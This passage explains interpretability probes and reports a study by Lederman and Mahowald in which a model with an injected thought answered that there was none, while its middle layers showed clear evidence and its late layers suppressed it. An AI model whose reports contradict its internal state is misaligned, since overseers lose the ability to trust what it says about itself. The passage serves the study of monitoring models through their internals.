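Instead of asking a model, researchers can examine its hidden states directly, for example with a probe. These readings have their own errors, as the word-length shortcuts showed. Researchers can check a probe against known answers, and letter questions work well for this because the correct count is always available.

Reading a model's layers from outside can reveal information that the model doesn't report. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which they had injected a thought into a model but the model answered that there was none. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, and the late layers then reduced this difference. For ordinary questions with an obvious answer of "no", injection made "yes" relatively less probable, so a general tendency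 to agree doesn't explain the result. When the model denied the injection, someone reading its middle layers would have had better evidence of it than someone who asked the model.
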